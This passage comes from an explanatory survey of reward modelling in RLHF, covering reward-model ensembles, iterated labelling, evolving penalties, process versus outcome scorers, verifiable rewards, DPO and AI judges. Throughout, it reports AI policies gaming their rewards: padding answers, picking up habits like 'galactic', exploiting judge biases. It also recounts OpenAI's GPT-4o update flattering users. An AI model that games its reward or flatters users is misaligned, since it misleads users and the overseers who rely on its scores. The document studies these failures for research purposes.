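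Some errors survived because all the reward models in the ensemble shared them, and an ensemble can flag an answer only if its members disagree about it. About 8% of the answers in the assistant training data were in list format, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half were. Summaries doubled in length, although labelers had preferred only slightly longer ones. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave it fewer chances to make errors. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the members can all extend the same mistaken pattern to answers very different from the training data.

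### New labels during training

In 2017, collecting new comparisons during training stopped the endless volleys in Pong. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi measured how much this helps with language models. In each of four rounds, they collected new labels on the latest policy's answers, retrained the reward model and optimized the policy again. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, especially when they kept the comparisons from all earlier rounds. For most versions of the method, the gains tapered off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

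The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Restarting from the original policy each round was safer but limited how far the optimization could go.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, also found the damage hard to undo. In one version of their method, they regularly check a small sample of answers with an expert and update the reward model when quality starts to fall. The expert was a stronger AI model that wrote detailed critiques as well as scores. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments. Training it with a reward model that learned from the critiques improved it as much as training it directly on the expert's scores, with a tenth as many expert judgments. In a separate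 story-writing test, reward models that learned only the numerical scores were much easier to overoptimize.

Choosing which answers to compare can save labels too. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons and used the reward model's uncertainty to decide which answers to compare next. Their policy needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. Earlier methods of continuous updating had collapsed after a number of batches, but adding a small positive constant to each training signal prevented this. The result is consistent with the limit that Aouad and colleagues derived, which applies to pairs chosen in advance.

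All three projects used AI models in place of human labelers. They show that new labels can keep a reward model's scores close to the labeler's judgments, but they don't test what happens when those judgments are wrong.

### Penalties written during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize, a method that leaves the reward model unchanged and adds penalties while the policy trains. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for recurring flaws that the reward model seems to score highly, and writes at most one new penalty. A second model checks every answer against the current list of penalties, and each match lowers the answer's score by half a point. A penalty leaves the list when the flaw it targets stops appearing.

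The team tested this on counseling replies and short stories. Without the penalties, the reward-model score climbed throughout, but the policies picked up strange habits. The share of counseling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and almost all the stories ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Scores on outside benchmarks rose and then fell:

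| Task and training method | Best benchmark score | Score at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. The method can detect a habit only after it appears in the answers. The main counseling scores came from the same language model that wrote the penalties, which could have favored the method, but two other judges also scored it higher.

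Baldo and colleagues also tried repairing the reward model. They supplemented the original 30,000 or so training pairs with about 15,000 that marked the discovered habits as worse, then trained a new policy against the resulting reward model. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, but the new policy's habits were mostly different. The new reward model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the old one, so one could not tell from test accuracy that either could be exploited.

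### Errors found in practice

Length bias and inherited values, described below, are faults of learned preference scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o update and its "goblins" are better-known cases of training going wrong through a reward. But OpenAI did not describe the form of the reward signals, so those signals may or may not have come from a reward model of the kind described here.

**Length.** OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT's trainers preferred longer answers, and the same preference appears in public data. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one dataset of chatbot comparisons, the preferred answers averaged 1,055 tokens and the rejected ones 624. Some of that difference may reflect quality, since a fuller answer can be better.

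Rufus-Air is Amazon's published recipe for training an assistant from an open language model. Its final stage uses a learned reward model and subtracts a penalty from the scores of overlong answers. The penalty was needed partly because earlier stages had made answers longer without making them correspondingly more useful. Chang and colleagues put the reward-model stage last, after training on rewards such as checked math answers and code tests, to give the policy less time to exploit the learned score.

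**The GPT-4o update.** On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

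The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. The trial measured users' approval, which was also part of what the new signal rewarded, so it was poorly suited to catching an assistant that was too eager to please.

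ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) connects the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers containing either word.

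OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet creature words increased at nearly the same relative rate when it was off. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because the company reused the model's own answers as training examples. It retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed the same habit. The pattern probably went unnoticed for so long partly because a single mention of a goblin does little harm to an answer.

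Preference data may not overwrite what a reward model learned in its earlier training as a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers asked each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. In one pair trained by the same developer on the same preference data, the Gemma version gave its top scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom". More generally, Llama versions favored words about individual achievement, while Gemma versions favored words about relationships. The underlying language models had the same leanings before any reward training.

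Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training, then stopped closing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that many did not close the gap between either group and reward models built on a third base, Alibaba's Qwen. One-word answers are a narrow test, and the experiments don't show how much the leaning changes a finished assistant. But they suggest another reason ensembles miss shared errors: five reward models built on the same language model may all start with the same values.

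## Step-by-step scorers, implicit reward models and AI judges

The reward models described so far are separate networks, trained on people's choices, that give a single number to a finished answer. Researchers have since changed each part of that design by scoring the steps of an answer separately, doing without the separate network, and replacing people's judgments with an AI model's.

### Scoring steps instead of answers

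Suppose a student has read 16 pages of a 64-page booklet, and a language model has to work out the percentage. It writes:

1. The fraction read is 16/64.
2. Cancel the 6 on top with the 6 on the bottom, which leaves 1/4.
3. 1/4 is 25%.

The answer is right, but step 2 is invalid. For 36 pages out of 64, the same trick gives 3/4, or 75%, instead of the correct 56.25%.

An *outcome reward model* learns to predict whether the final answer is right, so this solution counts as a success in its training data despite the mistake in step 2. A *process reward model* learns from labels on individual steps and should catch the mistake. If it estimates the probabilities that the three steps are correct as 0.99, 0.05 and 0.95, multiplying them gives the whole solution a score of about 0.05. The labels record correctness rather than preference, but people still have to judge the steps when no program can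 check them.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two on grade-school word problems. The outcome labels came from checking final answers against known ones. For the process labels, people marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions written by a model. A policy with 70 billion parameters then wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and the reward model's scores determined which one to submit. The table shows the results for a policy trained to imitate human-written solutions.

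| How the system chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers that contained a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no reward model | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both reward models helped a lot, and the difference between them is too small to mean much, since the people who rated the steps often disagreed. The outcome model had apparently learned to check steps without any step labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognizing a sound step is easier for a network than working out the answer. They warned that the result might be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

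*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) found a clearer advantage for process labels on MATH, a harder set of problems. Labelers judged 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The team picked solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because each had to contain a mistake the model had missed. The final process model chose among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem and picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for an outcome model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

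The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the team also ran a controlled test that used a large process model to label the same data for smaller ones. Step labels still gave better results. OpenAI had a stronger base model, many more labels and harder problems than DeepMind, any of which could explain the larger gap.

Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among solutions, not to train a policy. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that training a policy directly on step scores is riskier, because the policy can exploit systematic flaws in the scorer without reasoning any better. For example, if the reward is the sum of the step scores, a policy can raise its reward by padding its solution with true but useless steps.

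Uesato and colleagues also made a safety argument for judging steps, but did not test it. An assistant rewarded for a user's overall satisfaction could gain by nudging the user toward tastes that are easier to satisfy. If people rate each action separately, a later change in the user's tastes doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it, which removes that incentive.

### Verifiable rewards

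A *verifiable reward* comes from a check, such as comparing an answer with a known one or running a program's tests, and involves no human preferences or learned scorer. When a training problem has a known answer, an outcome reward model can only estimate what the check establishes directly, so developers can leave the model out. The model remains useful after training, when a system has to choose among several answers and nobody yet knows the correct one.

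By 2026, verifiable rewards had become a standard way to train reasoning wherever a program can check the result. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats them as a main approach alongside human and AI feedback. Researchers still study process reward models, sometimes as a supplement to verifiable rewards. In *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026), an answer checker supplies the basic reward of 0 or 1, and a small network adds a score based on the policy's internal activity instead of its text. With policies of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the added score raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight tries by an average of 2.88 percentage points.

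It is harder to establish how the leading laboratories combine these rewards. Lambert describes industrial RLHF as closed, so outsiders cannot check how training data shaped a finished model.

A final-answer check can also be gamed, since the cancelled sixes would pass it. In DeepMind's experiment, one policy trained only on final answers reached the correct answer to a word problem after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". Of this policy's solutions with correct answers, 12.4% contained a wrong step, even with an outcome reward model choosing which solutions to submit. Training the policy on the outcome model's scores instead of the exact check cut that figure to 5.5%. The ratings were noisy, but the result suggests that a learned scorer can sometimes provide information about the reasoning that an exact answer check does not.

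*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues, by contrast, that a process reward model lets a policy game the reward at each step, a problem that verifiable rewards had removed from the final answer. It proposes using a program instead to check each step's input and output against their declared types. A policy can't pass such a check through persuasive wording, but a step can produce the right type of output and still be wrong.

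None of this helps with a poem, an apology or a choice between two clear explanations. Developers still need preferences for these, but they don't necessarily need a separate network to learn those preferences.

### The reward model inside the policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on human comparisons directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the KL-penalized objective. With π₀ for the starting policy and π for the best one, the exact solution of that objective is

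π(A) = π₀(A) × exp(r(A) / β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the sum of π₀ × exp(r / β) over every possible answer to the prompt, which is far too many to add up. But taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(A) = β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) + β log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. When we subtract r(B) from r(A), the term β log Z cancels:

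r(A) − r(B) = β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β log(π(B) / π₀(B))

Everything on the right can be computed from the two policies. DPO puts this gap into the usual Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The quantity β log(π / π₀) is the *implicit reward*, so an answer's score depends on how much training has changed its probability.

If β is 0.1 and training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the other's, their implicit rewards are 0.1 × log 2, or 0.069, and −0.069. The gap is 0.139, which gives a predicted preference of 53.5%. A prediction of 88% needs a gap of 2, so the odds between the answers must shift by a factor of about 485 million. Long answers can reach this through small changes to each token's probability, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. With two 200-token answers, it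 is enough to raise each token's probability by about 5% in the preferred answer and lower it by about 5% in the other.

In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarizing and answering single questions. It is also simpler and takes less compute, because the policy doesn't have to generate new answers during training. DPO still learns only from preferences, so if a labeler favors long answers, the policy learns that bias. Circular preferences also cause the same trouble as before.

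The paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model", which is mathematically correct. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the implicit reward can represent any set of scores the Bradley–Terry model allows, apart from a constant for each prompt, which comparisons can't determine anyway. The proof doesn't show that the scores will be good for answers outside the training data.

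Overoptimization can still occur without a separate scorer. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods. They varied the penalty strength β and had GPT-4 compare the results with the dataset's own summaries. As the policies moved farther from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell, a pattern described well by the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning. With weak penalties, quality often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The implicit reward's accuracy at predicting preferences was almost unrelated to the quality of a DPO policy's summaries.

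They attribute this to the comparisons covering only a tiny fraction of possible answers, which leaves the rest unconstrained. Imagine a prompt with three possible answers, where A and B start out equally likely. One labeler prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B remain equally likely, whether the policy splits its probability between them or gives almost all of it to C. DPO doesn't involve the search through which an ordinary RLHF policy finds answers that the reward model overrates, but probability can still drift to answers that nobody has compared.

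Implicit reward models are also less accurate when responses are reworded. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary and implicit reward models trained from the same language models, with the same data and loss. In a small test, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of model learned to rank the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%.

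An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal state, which tends to be similar for sentences with similar meanings. An implicit reward instead depends on the probability of the particular words used. Raising the probability of "I agree" can take probability away from "That's right", so a response can lose reward even when it means the same thing as the preferred one.

Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to produce good answers as well as recognize them. They used the round-trip problem, which DeepMind's researchers had given as an example of a problem that is easier to check than to solve. The implicit model recognized valid trips in 99.3% of test pairs but could not produce any, so it had learned to judge answers without learning to generate them.

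The weakness is specific to wording. When reward models trained on general chat judged mathematics or code, the implicit ones did as well as the ordinary ones or better.

### AI models as judges

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, kept the separate scorer but used a language model to make some of the comparisons. Researchers wrote a set of principles, and the language model read pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted a principle better. A preference model learned from these AI labels on harmlessness and from human comparisons on helpfulness, and its score then served as the reward. For harmlessness, people influenced the outcome mainly by writing principles instead of judging thousands of answers.

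AI labels are much cheaper than human ones, but they have their own biases. Pan and colleagues point to self-preference, where a judge favors text like its own, and position bias, where it favors an answer because of its position in the prompt. Developers can detect position bias by swapping the answers and running the judge again. Self-preference is harder to remove, and a policy can exploit it by imitating the judge's style.

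A *generative reward model* is a language model that gives its judgment in words. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes three formats: a single yes or no about the final answer, a verdict on every step, and a written reason before each verdict. When training needs a number, developers can use the probability the model assigns to the word "Yes".

How accurate such judges are depends heavily on the material. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, tested them on 331 sets of two to four research reports, with the reports in each set answering the same question at similar length. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, used shorter answers to ordinary chat requests. The table compares two of the models that appear in both tests:

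| Model | Research reports | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model acting as judge | 78.9 | 77.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters), a conventional reward model | 61.6 | 84.1 |

The small conventional model did better than the general model on familiar material but much worse on long reports, which it had not been specially trained to judge. The general model did about equally well on both. Its lead on reports may be somewhat inflated, because the reference scores came from other AI judges, including a larger Gemini model, and people removed only the cases where they completely disagreed. Some judges also did worse when they had more reports to compare. GPT-4.1 chose the better of two reports 92% of the time but the best of three only 60%. Liu and colleagues found that judges sometimes chose unsuitable criteria or lacked the up-to-date knowledge to assess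 a report.

A written explanation makes a verdict easier to inspect, but the verdict may not be based on it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a judge that lists criteria, compares two answers on each one and then names a winner. When reinforcement learning rewarded the judge only for naming the correct winner, its accuracy on the winner rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but its accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

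The remedy also resembles a process reward model. Chen and colleagues trained a second model to compare answers on one criterion at a time, without seeing the judge's verdict, and rewarded the judge for agreeing with that model. They also used good sets of criteria to guide the judge during training. The judge's accuracy rose to 76.7% in picking the winner and 65.8% on the criteria. The method still used human preferences, since the training data consisted largely of preference pairs.

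Many developers now write the criteria down in advance, as a *rubric*, and have a judge score each answer against every item. The combined score becomes the reward for open-ended tasks that no program can check. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that giving the items equal weight does not give them equal influence. Suppose a judge awards 10 points for citing a source but only 2 for a sound argument, and 0 when either is missing. An answer with a source and an unsound argument averages 5, while one with a sound argument and no source averages 1. A policy trained on these scores would learn to cite sources before it learned to argue soundly.

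Rescaling the items to have equal influence made the rankings worse. On one dataset, the share of answer groups ranked in perfect order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because scaling up an item with a small gap also magnifies the judge's random errors. Fan and colleagues had more success limiting how far any one item can separate two answers.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark "a proxy for a proxy" because it stands in for a good reward, which stands in for what people want. The first widely used benchmark, RewardBench, became a poor guide as reward models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top models of the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

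RewardBench 2 is a harder test, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. In most categories, a reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing gets 25%. In another category, each prompt has several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The model should score every correct color above every wrong answer without strongly favoring red over green. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

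Malik and colleagues then checked whether the scores predicted how well reward models work in practice. The scores were good predictors for best-of-n sampling, which makes sense because choosing the best of several answers from an unchanged policy is close to what the benchmark tests. They were helpful but not sufficient for reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps producing new kinds of answers. The trained policy could be significantly worse if the reward model and the policy came from different families of language model. A developer who picks the top-scoring reward model may therefore get a worse policy than one who picks a lower-scoring model built on the same base as the policy.
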